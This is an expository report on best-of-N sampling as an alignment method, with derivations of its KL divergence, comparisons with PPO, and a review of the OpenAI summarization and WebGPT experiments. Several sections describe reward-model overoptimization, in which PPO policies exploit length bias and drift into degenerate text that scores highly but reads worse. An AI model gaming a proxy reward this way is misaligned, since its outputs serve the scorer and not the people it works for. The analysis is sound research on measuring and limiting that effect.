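# Best-of-N sampling as an alignment method: how it works, how it is used in RLHF, and how it compares with reinforcement learning

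## Best-of-N sampling and the RLHF pipeline it came from

Best-of-N sampling is a way of getting better answers from a language model without changing the model. The model writes N answers to one prompt, a second model scores them, and only the highest-scoring answer is kept. The scorer is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an OpenAI paper on training models to summarize Reddit posts, briefly describes the method in an appendix as "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning". Best-of-N shares most of its components with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that produces the reward model.

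### The pipeline

RLHF begins with a model that has already learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains this model on prompts paired with human answers to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts paired with the posters' own short summaries. The resulting starting model does the task tolerably, but fine-tuning trains it to assign high probability to human text, and this objective treats a made-up fact and an unlucky choice of synonym as the same kind of mistake. The model also learns to imitate the poor demonstrations along with the good ones.

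In the next step, human labelers read a post and two summaries and choose the better summary. The OpenAI group gathered 64,832 of these comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains that researchers usually ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The judgments are still noisy. On one subset of the summaries, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

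Those comparisons train the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues took a fine-tuned summarizer and added an output that produces a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. That value is the probability the reward model gives to the choice the labeler actually made, under a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. So training pushes hardest on the pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order.

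The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change it. A score of 1.9 therefore has no meaning by itself. The OpenAI group set zero at the average score of the human reference summaries, but only as a convention. The lack of an absolute scale doesn't limit best-of-N, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

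The last step optimizes the language model against the reward model. The standard algorithm in early RLHF systems was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. It starts from a copy of the starting model, samples answers, scores them, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. It also limits how far any single update can move the model. The quantity it tries to raise is

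R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives to it. The first term rewards a high score. The second subtracts a penalty when the model in training gives an answer a higher probability than the starting model does, and β scales that penalty. Averaged over the answers of the model in training, the log ratio is the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. In the main runs β was 0.05, and the larger of the two final models ended 14 nats from its starting point, so its average penalty was about 0.7 points of reward.

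Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty: it keeps the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more here because the reward model is only an estimate fitted to a limited set of summaries. Without the penalty, optimization will move toward answers that the reward model scores too highly. Training the model with 6.7 billion parameters using PPO took about 320 GPU-days.

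### The algorithm, and one prompt worked through

Best-of-N uses the RLHF pipeline up to and including the reward model but omits the reinforcement learning. Its inputs are a prompt x, the starting model, a reward model r, the number of samples N and a sampling temperature.

1. Draw N answers to x independently from the starting model at the chosen temperature.
2. Compute r(x, y) for each answer.
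3. Return the answer with the highest score (the argmax).

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so all N answers are the same and there is nothing to select. Stiennon and colleagues drew their candidates at 0.7, although they had found that single summaries were best at 0. The right setting depends on the model. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, puts it between 1.2 and 1.3 for a model already trained with RLHF, when drawing 10 to 100 answers. Even a high temperature may not help much, because the N answers often differ in wording but mean nearly the same thing, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

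Best-of-N has no KL penalty, but it stays tied to the starting model because it only chooses among answers that model generates. N controls the strength of optimization, roughly as β does in PPO, with a larger N meaning stronger optimization. PPO requires heavy computation once, during training, while best-of-N needs no training beyond the reward model but must generate and score N answers for every prompt.

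In an invented example, the writer of a post lent a bicycle to a roommate, who bent the wheel and won't pay for the repair. The writer asks whether to take the cost out of their next shared bill. The starting model produces four summaries of the post, whose scores are also invented.

| | Summary | Score | Rank by a careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lent my roommate my bike, he bent the wheel and won't pay. Can I take the repair out of our next shared bill? | 1.9 | 1 |
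| B | Trouble with my roommate over a bike. | 0.4 | 3 |
| C | My roommate lent me his bike and I bent the wheel. | −1.6 | 4 |
| D | I lent my roommate my bike and he brought it back with a bent wheel and refuses to pay for the repair, so now I'm upset and we aren't speaking. What should I do? | 2.3 | 2 |

With N = 3, drawing only the first three summaries, best-of-N correctly returns A. With N = 4, it returns D, which is worse because it invents the detail that the two aren't speaking and replaces the writer's question with a generic one.

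The invented scores are based on errors that the OpenAI group measured. Its reward models were very good at catching swapped roles, as in C, and the larger one scored the correct version higher about 97% of the time. But they were biased toward longer summaries. When human editors improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only 63 to 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures), while people preferred it 76% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, the reward model and people both favored it about 89% of the time. The stock question also has a precedent, in posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. The smaller reward model scored a reference summary higher with "What should I do?" added to the end about two times in three, and the larger one did so about one time in four.

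D leads A by 0.4 points, which under the reward model's formula gives D only a 60% chance of being the preferred summary. Step 3 still selects D, as it would with a lead of ten points, because it uses just the order of the scores.

### Reranking before 2020, and what "rejection sampling" means

Choosing among finished candidates is older than reward models. *Llama 2* credits the same strategy for language models to Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, whose *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) first appeared in 2019. They trained a network to tell human text from machine text, drew a set of continuations from a language model, and picked one at random with probability proportional to e^(−energy), where low energy means human-looking. If the four scores above were negative energies, D would be picked 54% of the time, A 36%, B 8% and C 1%. This rule is softer than the argmax,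 and the scorer was not trained on preferences. Deng and colleagues note the similarity to reranking in parsing and machine translation, citing work from 2004. Compared with this earlier work, the main change in 2020 was where the score came from.

The naming is a mess. Many RLHF papers call best-of-N "rejection sampling", and the term has a different and much older meaning in statistics. There it is a way to draw from a distribution that one cannot sample directly: draw from an easier distribution, accept the draw with a calculated probability, and otherwise throw it away and try again. The accepted draws then follow the intended distribution exactly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, work out the connection. The distribution that maximizes PPO's objective is the starting model's distribution with each answer's probability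 multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled. To sample from it, accept an answer with probability

e^((r − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest score among the candidates. At β = 0.5, their usual setting, a draw of D always passes, a draw of A passes 45% of the time, B about 2%, and C almost never. As β shrinks toward zero everything but the top answer fails, and the procedure turns into best-of-N.

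Keeping N small provides some regularization in best-of-N, because a few samples from the starting model will rarely include anything very strange. Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method relies too much on the reward model and has no regularization at all, which seems a little strong. Their conclusion is true of a fixed set of candidates.

Rejection sampling in the statistical sense is still used in work on the same problem. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) has a baseline that draws whole answers and accepts each with probability proportional to a score. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) accepts or rejects at every step of generation, and notes that the method rejects more proposals as the desired alignment gets stronger, until it becomes infeasible. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it always stops after N draws, but it gives up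 the guarantee about which distribution the output follows. In this report, "best-of-N" always means the argmax rule.

Best-of-N can be confused with majority voting and pass@N, mostly in work on mathematics and code. Majority voting also draws N answers, but it uses no scorer and returns the most common final answer. Pass@N is a measurement, the share of problems for which at least one of N answers is correct. Suppose four attempts at a sum give 12, 12, 15 and 9, the correct answer is 15, and the reward model scores the 9 highest. Majority voting returns 12, best-of-N returns 9, and pass@4 counts the problem as solved. Best-of-N therefore can't exceed pass@N on the same draws, and any gap between them comes from the scorer choosing a wrong answer when a correct one was available. Majority voting also requires that separate attempts can give the same answer, so it is useless for the four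 summaries of the bicycle post.

### Three uses of the same selection

An operator can run best-of-N whenever a user asks a question: the model generates N answers, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This is inference-time alignment in the strict sense, because it changes the outputs without changing the model's weights.

A developer can instead run best-of-N before release and train the model on the selected answers, which is usually called rejection sampling fine-tuning. Users then need only one answer per question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the statisticians' survey, also describes best-of-N as the same generate-and-score procedure without the fine-tuning. When a checker only marks answers right or wrong, many answers tie for the top score, and *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the term rejection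 sampling fine-tuning for keeping all the correct ones. Selected answers can also help train the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues sent labelers answers selected by best-of-N, with N ranging from 8 to 512, and added the resulting comparisons to the training data for later reward models.

The literature often conflates using best-of-N to choose a model's answers with using it to select training data. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) describes rejection sampling as a decoding strategy that generates labels for fine-tuning, and cites Llama 2 and WebGPT as evidence that it works. But WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing question answerer from 2021, used best-of-N to choose the answer it gave, while Llama 2 was trained on the selected answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* also cites both systems as using rejection sampling for fine-tuning,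 and Lambert lists both among the works that use it. The distinction matters for claims about how common best-of-N is, because training a model on selected answers is not evidence that anyone reranks answers for live users.

The remaining use of best-of-N is to study the reward model itself rather than to produce answers. Researchers raise N, which optimizes harder against the score, and ask people whether the selected answers are improving. Stiennon and colleagues did this with N up to 2048, using several reward models and ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping at a smaller N than selecting by the reward models, and at a much lower level of human preference.

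Best-of-N suits this kind of experiment because it depends only on the order of the scores. ROUGE and reward model scores are on different scales, so PPO would need a different β for each, while best-of-N simply picks the sample with the highest score. A formula in N alone also gives best-of-N's KL divergence from the starting model, which measures the amount of optimization. For a PPO model, the researcher has to estimate this divergence from samples.

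## How much selection from N samples changes the output distribution

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so replacing each score with its rank doesn't change which sample is selected. How much selection changes the model's output distribution therefore depends, to a good approximation, only on N.

### From scores to ranks

For a given prompt, let u(y) be the probability that a new answer from the starting model scores no higher than y. An answer with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the model's answers to that prompt. If no two answers tie, which we assume for now, then u for a random answer from the model is uniform between 0 and 1, however the scores are distributed. This is because a tenth of answers lie in the top tenth, and likewise for any other fraction.

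Best-of-N draws N such ranks and keeps the largest. The largest is below u only if all N are, which happens with probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, N·u^(N−1), and so the distribution of best-of-N's answers is

π_N(y|x) = N · u(y)^(N−1) · π₀(y|x)

where π₀ is again the starting model. At N = 4 the very best answers become four times as probable as before, and an answer of middling rank becomes half as probable, since 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5. The break-even rank is 0.63. At N = 16 the break-even rank is 0.83, and the middling answer is now 2,048 times less probable than it was. No answer ever becomes more than N times as probable as it was under the starting model.

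The winner's average rank is the integral of u · N·u^(N−1) from 0 to 1, which equals N/(N+1). This is also the win rate of best-of-N against a single fresh sample when the reward model is the judge. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain this win rate with a counting argument in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If we draw N + 1 answers from the starting model, using N for best-of-N and one as the fresh sample, each is equally likely to have the top score. The fresh sample therefore wins with probability 1/(N+1), and best-of-N wins with probability N/(N+1).

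This argument holds even if the reward model is bad. If the model gave every answer a random score, best-of-4 would still win 80% of comparisons judged by those scores. N/(N+1) is therefore a win rate under the proxy reward, and human preference has to be measured separately.

The KL divergence takes one more line. The log ratio of π_N to π₀ is log N + (N−1) log u (logarithms here are natural). Under the winner's density, log u averages −1/N, and therefore

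KL = log N − (N−1)/N

Stiennon and colleagues gave this formula in an appendix, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure how hard they were optimizing. When N is large, the divergence is almost one nat below log N, the value that OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of such experiments, describes as a natural first guess. Sampling until an answer lands in the top 1/N of the distribution would give a divergence of exactly log N nats from the starting model. Best-of-N is less strict and so diverges less, because its winner falls outside the top 1/N about a third of the time.

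### Why returns diminish

| N | Proxy win rate against one sample | KL (nats) | Average score gain if scores are normal (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 3.24 |

Picking the best of four samples raises the average score by about one standard deviation. Going from four samples to 16 adds another 0.74, and going from 16 to 64 adds 0.58. The gains shrink because, in a normal distribution, the chance of a score more than t standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of N samples tends to score near the level that only one sample in N exceeds, and setting e^(−t²/2) equal to 1/N gives t = √(2 log N). This approximation is too high at practical sizes (3.72 instead of 3.24 at N = 1,000), but it correctly shows that the score grows with the square root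 of log N, while compute grows in proportion to N.

Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that if the starting model's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², then no policy at a given KL divergence from that model can raise the average score by more than √(2σ² · KL). This limit applies to reinforcement learning as well as best-of-N. It is 1.13 standard deviations at the KL divergence of best-of-4 and 3.44 at that of best-of-1,000, so best-of-N already achieves most of the possible gain.

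Reward model scores need not be normally distributed, though. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider scores whose tails fall off as e^(−t^θ), up to a scale factor. The normal case is θ = 2, and a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The expected maximum then grows as (log N)^(1/θ). With θ = 1 it grows like log N, and with θ = 0.5 like the square of log N, so returns in score diminish much more slowly than in the normal case. These higher scores don't necessarily mean better outputs, since an extreme score may be an extreme error in the reward model. If the scores instead have a ceiling, gains stop once N is large enough to reach it.

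The logarithm in the KL formula also limits how far best-of-N can move a model, because doubling N adds less than 0.7 nats. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically move a model about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to move it as far. By the same formula, the larger PPO summarizer of Stiennon and colleagues, which ended 14 nats from its starting point, corresponds to an N of about 3.3 million. Equal KL doesn't mean equal quality, though, and OpenAI adds that for small budgets best-of-N achieves more per nat than reinforcement learning.

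### When answers repeat or tie

The derivation assumed that ranks are spread evenly over the whole interval. But a language model has a countable set of possible answers, some of which may be quite probable, so the ranks increase in jumps. Beirami and colleagues show that log N − (N−1)/N is in general only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers had treated it as exact.

Their simplest example has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the bad one only if all N draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^N. At N = 4, the true divergence is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. At N = 16, the good answer is almost certain and the true divergence is 0.69, close to its maximum of log 2, because a probability of one half can at most double. The formula gives 1.84 at N = 16 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. If ties count as half a win, the win rate against the starting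 model approaches 75% rather than 100%, because the starting model also produces the good answer half the time.

For longer answers the formula can be very accurate. Beirami and colleagues prove that it overshoots by at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 64 is below 0.01 nats. A free-form paragraph sampled at a reasonable temperature usually meets that condition easily. The formula becomes inaccurate when N is large enough that the samples regularly include the top-scoring answer. If that answer has probability ε, the overshoot eventually grows like log(Nε), without limit.

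For a short factual question such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around N = 20 with Google's Gemma 9B model. Beirami and colleagues picked their prompts by hand to show the effect. In this test, they scored each answer by its probability under the model, which favors the answers most likely to repeat. The test shows that the error can occur with a real model, but not how often it does.

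Ties between different answers have a similar effect. If a checker marks answers only right or wrong, 10% of answers to a prompt are right, and ties are broken at random, best-of-N can at most return a random correct answer. Its divergence therefore levels off at log 10, or 2.3 nats, as N grows. Mroueh extends the upper bound to such cases. The proof starts with exponentially distributed random numbers, for which the divergence between the largest of N draws and a single draw is exactly log N − (N−1)/N. It then converts these numbers into scores and the scores into answers. Processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase the divergence between them, so the formula remains an upper bound. It is exact if the conversion loses no information, as when scores are continuous and every answer has a different score.

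The correction works in best-of-N's favor. A chart of win rate against KL that uses the formula places best-of-N too far from the starting model, so its real trade-off is at least as good as the chart suggests. Beirami and colleagues also propose a better estimate, which takes into account the probability ε that the starting model gave to the returned answer:

(1−ε)^N · [log N + (N−1) log(1−ε) − (N−1)/N] + [1 − (1−ε)^N] · log([1 − (1−ε)^N]/ε)

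For the two-answer example at N = 4, the estimate is 0.50 and the true divergence is 0.46. The estimate never exceeds the old formula's value. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that on average it never falls below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials support the conjecture.

### Best-of-N and the ideal KL-regularized policy

If PPO could reach any distribution at all, its objective would be highest at the one that statistical rejection sampling aims for:

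π_β(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β). The first term is a constant, and the second is zero only when π is π_β, so nothing else does as well. This distribution is called the exponentially tilted policy. A trained PPO model only approximates it, which means that a theorem about best-of-N and the tilted policy isn't yet a theorem about best-of-N and PPO.

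Both policies multiply the starting model's probabilities by a factor that rises with the score. Best-of-N's factor depends on the output's rank and never exceeds N, while the tilted policy's factor depends on the size of the score. For example, suppose the starting model can write only the four summaries of the bicycle post, each with probability 25%.

| Summary | Score | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy, β = 0.5 | Tilted policy, β = 0.5, if D scored 11.9 |
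|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2.3 | 68.4% | 67.9% | almost 100% |
| A | 1.9 | 25.4% | 30.5% | almost 0% |
| B | 0.4 | 5.9% | 1.5% | almost 0% |
| C | −1.6 | 0.4% | 0.03% | almost 0% |

With the original scores, the two policies are close. If the reward model greatly overrated D, the tilted policy would return D almost every time, while best-of-4 wouldn't change. Best-of-N would also stay the same if D deserved its large lead.

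Best-of-N and the tilted policy can coincide exactly. Setting their factors equal gives r = b + β(N−1) log u, where b is the highest possible score and u is the score's quantile under the base policy. Since −log u is exponentially distributed, a score's distance below the maximum must be too. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a single output with no ties. If it holds, and scores lie an average distance s below the maximum, then best-of-N equals the tilted policy with β = s/(N−1) for every N, so raising N is the same as lowering β. There is no particular reason to expect scores from real reward models to follow this distribution.

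When scores are normally distributed, best-of-N only approximately matches the tilted policy. Tilting shifts the whole distribution upward without changing its shape, and the resulting gain is exactly Mroueh's limit of √(2σ² · KL). Based on the table above, best-of-N gets about 91% of that gain at the same KL when N = 4, and 94% when N = 1,000.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) give more general results for very long answers in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. They first prove that any policy that stays within the tilted policy's KL budget and comes within ε of its average reward must be within ε/β nats of the tilted policy. They then show that, for answers of m tokens and N = e^(mδ), best-of-N earns nearly the same reward per token as the tilted policy as m goes to infinity. The divergence between the two policies, divided by m, therefore goes to zero.

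Yang and colleagues make strong assumptions. They treat each token as an independent draw from one fixed distribution and the reward as a sum over tokens, so word order makes no difference. N also has to grow exponentially with the length of the answer. At a tenth of a nat per token, an answer of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 samples and one of 200 tokens needs about 485 million. Because the theorem divides the divergence by the answer's length, m, the total divergence may still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than m.

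Balasundaram and Rameshwar remove the independence assumption and let each token depend on a fixed window of preceding context, which is closer to how a language model works. The same limit holds. The reward still has to be a sum of local terms, so the result doesn't cover RLHF reward models, which judge an answer as a whole.

The theoretical results are weaker for ordinary values of N. Mroueh bounds the divergence between the two policies for scores between −M and M, with N = e^Δ, where Δ is the tilted policy's KL budget. This bound grows with N, so it doesn't show that the policies get closer. It contains a factor of e^(−Δ/2), or 1/√N, but it also contains e^(2M/β) − 1, and 2M/β must be at least log N for the tilted policy to move log N nats from the starting model. Numerical evidence is more encouraging. In simulations with randomly generated models and rewards, Yang and colleagues found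 a divergence below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000 when there were more than 1,000 possible outputs, and below 0.5 nats when there were fewer than ten. These results suggest that the closeness isn't limited to infinitely long answers, although random rewards lack the systematic errors of a trained reward model.

For a fixed β, best-of-N moves past the tilted policy toward the highest available score as N grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the argmax with a random choice among the N candidates, each chosen with probability proportional to e^(r/β). The divergence from the tilted policy then shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

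Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, get a much tighter result by maximizing win rate instead of average score. They argue that the size of a score is partly arbitrary, because human comparisons show only which answer is better. A policy's win rate against the starting model is its average rank. Maximizing that for a given KL divergence is the same problem as before, with the rank u in place of the score r, and the solution is proportional to π₀ · e^(cu), where the constant c sets the strength of the tilt.

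Best-of-N comes very close to this optimum. The largest gap is at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal policy at the same KL wins 67.6%. The gap shrinks as N grows because, near the top of the ranking, u^(N−1) is almost the same as e^(−(N−1)(1−u)), which is an exponential tilt of the rank, like the optimal policy. Gui and colleagues assume only that the scores are continuously distributed, which is a good approximation when every individual answer is improbable. But their theorem uses the same reward to select answers and to decide which answer wins. If that reward is a learned model, best-of-N is nearly optimal at winning comparisons scored by that model, but people may judge the answers differently.

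### Reading every smaller N off one pool

The formulas apply to the proxy reward, but researchers have to generate answers and judge them to measure how the true reward changes with N. The simplest method is to run best-of-N many times, judge the winners and average their scores, but each run uses N samples, and each new value of N requires new runs.

OpenAI describes a cheaper estimator, derived in Appendix I of the WebGPT paper. Draw one pool of M answers and sort it by proxy score. Any N answers from the pool are as good as a fresh set of N samples, so one can average the true reward of the winner over every possible subset of size N. There is no need to list the subsets. The answer ranked i from the bottom wins exactly when the other N − 1 members come from the i − 1 answers below it, so its weight in the average is

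C(i−1, N−1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average over random pools equals the true value for best-of-N, which is what it means for the estimator to be unbiased.

A pool of four answers contains six possible pairs, so for N = 2 each answer's weight is the fraction of those pairs in which it scores higher. The lowest-scoring answer scores higher in none, the second-lowest in one, the third in two and the highest in three, which gives weights of 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If the pool is the four bicycle summaries, ranked C, B, A, D from lowest to highest proxy score, and a careful reader grades them 1, 4, 9 and 6 out of 10 in that order, the estimated grade for N = 2 is (0 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 6)/6, or 6.67.

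The same four grades also give estimates of 5.0 for N = 1, 6.75 for N = 3 and 6.0 for N = 4. The average grade rises at first, then drops at N = 4 because the overrated summary D is always selected. A single prompt isn't enough to establish this pattern, and the estimate is noisiest when N equals the pool size, because it then depends entirely on one answer. A stable estimate requires many prompts or a pool much larger than the largest N of interest.

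## Best-of-N compared with PPO in the summarization and WebGPT experiments

Two OpenAI projects tested best-of-N and PPO with the same reward models and had people judge the outputs. In the 2020 project on summarizing Reddit posts, people rated the two methods about equally at equal reward. In WebGPT, the 2021 project on answering questions with a web browser, best-of-N did clearly better. Neither project was mainly about comparing the two methods, and the WebGPT result has several possible explanations.

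### Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues used models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and posts whose authors had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. Their main results come from PPO. Labelers preferred the smaller PPO model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with only 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The larger PPO model did even better.

Some of that improvement came from length, because the reward models were biased toward longer summaries and the PPO models learned to write them. The OpenAI group corrected for this with a regression that predicted labelers' choices from which two models were being compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. At equal length, labelers still preferred the larger PPO model's summaries to the human references about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than before the correction. Best-of-N selects with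 the same biased scores, but it can't pick summaries longer than those the supervised model already writes.

The group used best-of-N mostly as a research tool, including to supply summaries for labelers to compare. The counts in the paper's list of training data add up to about 11,900 comparisons that include a best-of-N summary and about 14,700 that include a PPO summary, out of 64,832 in total.

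The group also used best-of-N to test metrics. Selecting summaries by ROUGE, which measures word overlap, gave worse results than selecting by any of three reward models. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs of supervised summaries and about 50% of pairs from a PPO model, which is chance level. The larger reward model agreed with labelers on about 70% of the supervised pairs and 62% of the PPO pairs. The PPO pairs were also hard for people, and labelers agreed with each other on only about 60% of them.

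### Equal reward at unequal distance

Stiennon and colleagues found that at a given average reward, labelers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO model had a larger KL divergence from the supervised model. The paper reports this in two sentences of an appendix and marks the quality comparison "not shown", so we don't know how close the summaries were in quality.

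The list of training data includes 2,485 direct comparisons between a best-of-N summary and a PPO summary, but omits their outcomes. Nearly half of them come from three pairings in which both methods used the same 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and the same reward model.

| Best-of-N | KL (nats) | PPO penalty β | KL (nats) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 8 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 3.8 | 752 |
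| N = 64 | 3.2 | 0.07 | 9.4 | 218 |
| N = 512 | 5.2 | 0.05 | 19.0 | 216 |

In each pairing, PPO moved about three to four times as far as best-of-N. The paper doesn't say whether the group matched these pairs by reward. With 216 comparisons, a preference rate has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so a modest difference in quality could easily have been missed.

Best-of-512, at 5.2 nats, is also much closer to its starting point than the final 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model, at 14 nats. The two differ in both model size and reward model, so comparing 5.2 with 19.0 nats is fairer.

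PPO's extra distance from the starting model suggests that its training used KL inefficiently. The exponentially tilted policy has the lowest KL of all policies with the same average reward, so if PPO had reached it, PPO would be no farther from the start than best-of-N at equal reward. Some of PPO's movement must therefore have done nothing to raise the score. For example, the model could have drifted toward phrasings that the reward model neither favors nor penalizes.

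The exact size of the gap is less certain. The best-of-N distances come from the formula log N − (N−1)/N, which Beirami and colleagues showed is only an upper bound, so the true distances may be smaller. On the other hand, the formula measures distance from the distribution that produced the samples, here the supervised model at temperature 0.7, so it leaves out the effect of lowering the temperature from 1. If the PPO distances are measured from the supervised model at temperature 1, as is usual in training, the table overstates the gap somewhat.

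A later experiment on the same task casts some doubt on whether equal reward means equal quality. In *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023), best-of-8 and PPO had nearly the same average reward (5.98 and 6.01), but their win rates were 47.6% and 54.3%. These figures come from a single training run, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as the judge. The 2020 finding relied on human judges but was reported without numbers, so the question is still open.

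The OpenAI comparisons also became a standard test for new methods. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used them to evaluate a method for training a model on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper treated PPO and best-of-N as strong baselines and found that the method tended to match or outperform both with almost no tuning.

### What happened when PPO went too far

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize against a reward model before the summaries got worse. They trained a series of PPO models with different KL penalties against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, and labelers compared the resulting summaries with the human references. The summaries improved with light optimization. As optimization increased, labelers' preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

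The paper includes samples from an overoptimized model labeled "KL 250". Its summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of posts about learning gymnastics and about debt use nearly the same phrases. Stiennon and colleagues note that the samples still convey the rough gist of each post.

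Best-of-N can't get close to this point. If the label means 250 nats, best-of-N would need an N of about 10^109 to reach it, while the largest N tested, 2,048, reaches 6.6 nats. The supervised model would also almost never write such a sentence for best-of-N to select. Because the two methods covered very different KL ranges, the PPO curve doesn't show that best-of-N would have done better at the same KL.

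The reward model's training data may explain part of the failure. About 2,600 of its comparisons included a PPO summary, and all of those summaries came from a single model that was only 1.8 nats from its starting point. The group later collected about 8,300 comparisons between summaries from the PPO models at 9.4 and 19.0 nats, and added them to the training data for the final reward models.

### How WebGPT was built and tested

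In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions with the help of a text-only web browser. At each step the model receives a written description of the current page and issues a command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer supported by the passages it quoted. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

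The project collected about 6,000 demonstrations, in which people answered questions with the same browser, and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers. It used this data in four training methods, with models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters:

- Behavior cloning, which is supervised fine-tuning on the commands and answers in the demonstrations. The result is an imitation model, the starting model for the other methods.
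- Reward modeling on about 16,000 of the comparisons. The reward model scores an answer together with its references.
- Reinforcement learning with PPO, with the KL penalty measured from the imitation model.
- Best-of-N with N = 4, 16 or 64, which the paper calls rejection sampling. The samples can come from either the imitation model or the PPO model, and every attempt includes its own browsing.

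At 175 billion parameters, people preferred best-of-64 to the imitation model 68% of the time, and PPO to the imitation model 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues don't compare best-of-64 with PPO directly, but if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, these figures imply that best-of-64 would win about 61% of the time. PPO also moved much farther from the imitation model, to a KL divergence of about 12 nats per browsing episode, while the formula for best-of-N's KL divergence gives at most 3.2 nats for best-of-64. Using both methods together gave little benefit over best-of-64 alone, so they left PPO out of their final systems.

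The final 175-billion-parameter system was therefore the imitation model with best-of-64. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. For the Reddit comparison, the group removed all citations from the model's answers and hired new contractors, who received only minimal instructions. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56%, because the model's and demonstrators' answers both had references that labelers could check and were similar in style. A model that only imitates the demonstrators wouldn't be expected to exceed 50%, so feedback from human comparisons probably contributed, but neither figure compares best-of-N with PPO.

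Nakano and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed inference budget between a larger model and more samples. They found that some selection, but not too much, was usually worth the extra compute. The efficient combinations they chose were 760 million parameters with N = 4, 13 billion with N = 16, and 175 billion with N = 64. If compute is proportional to parameters times samples, each combination uses roughly 50 to 70 times as much as the one before it.

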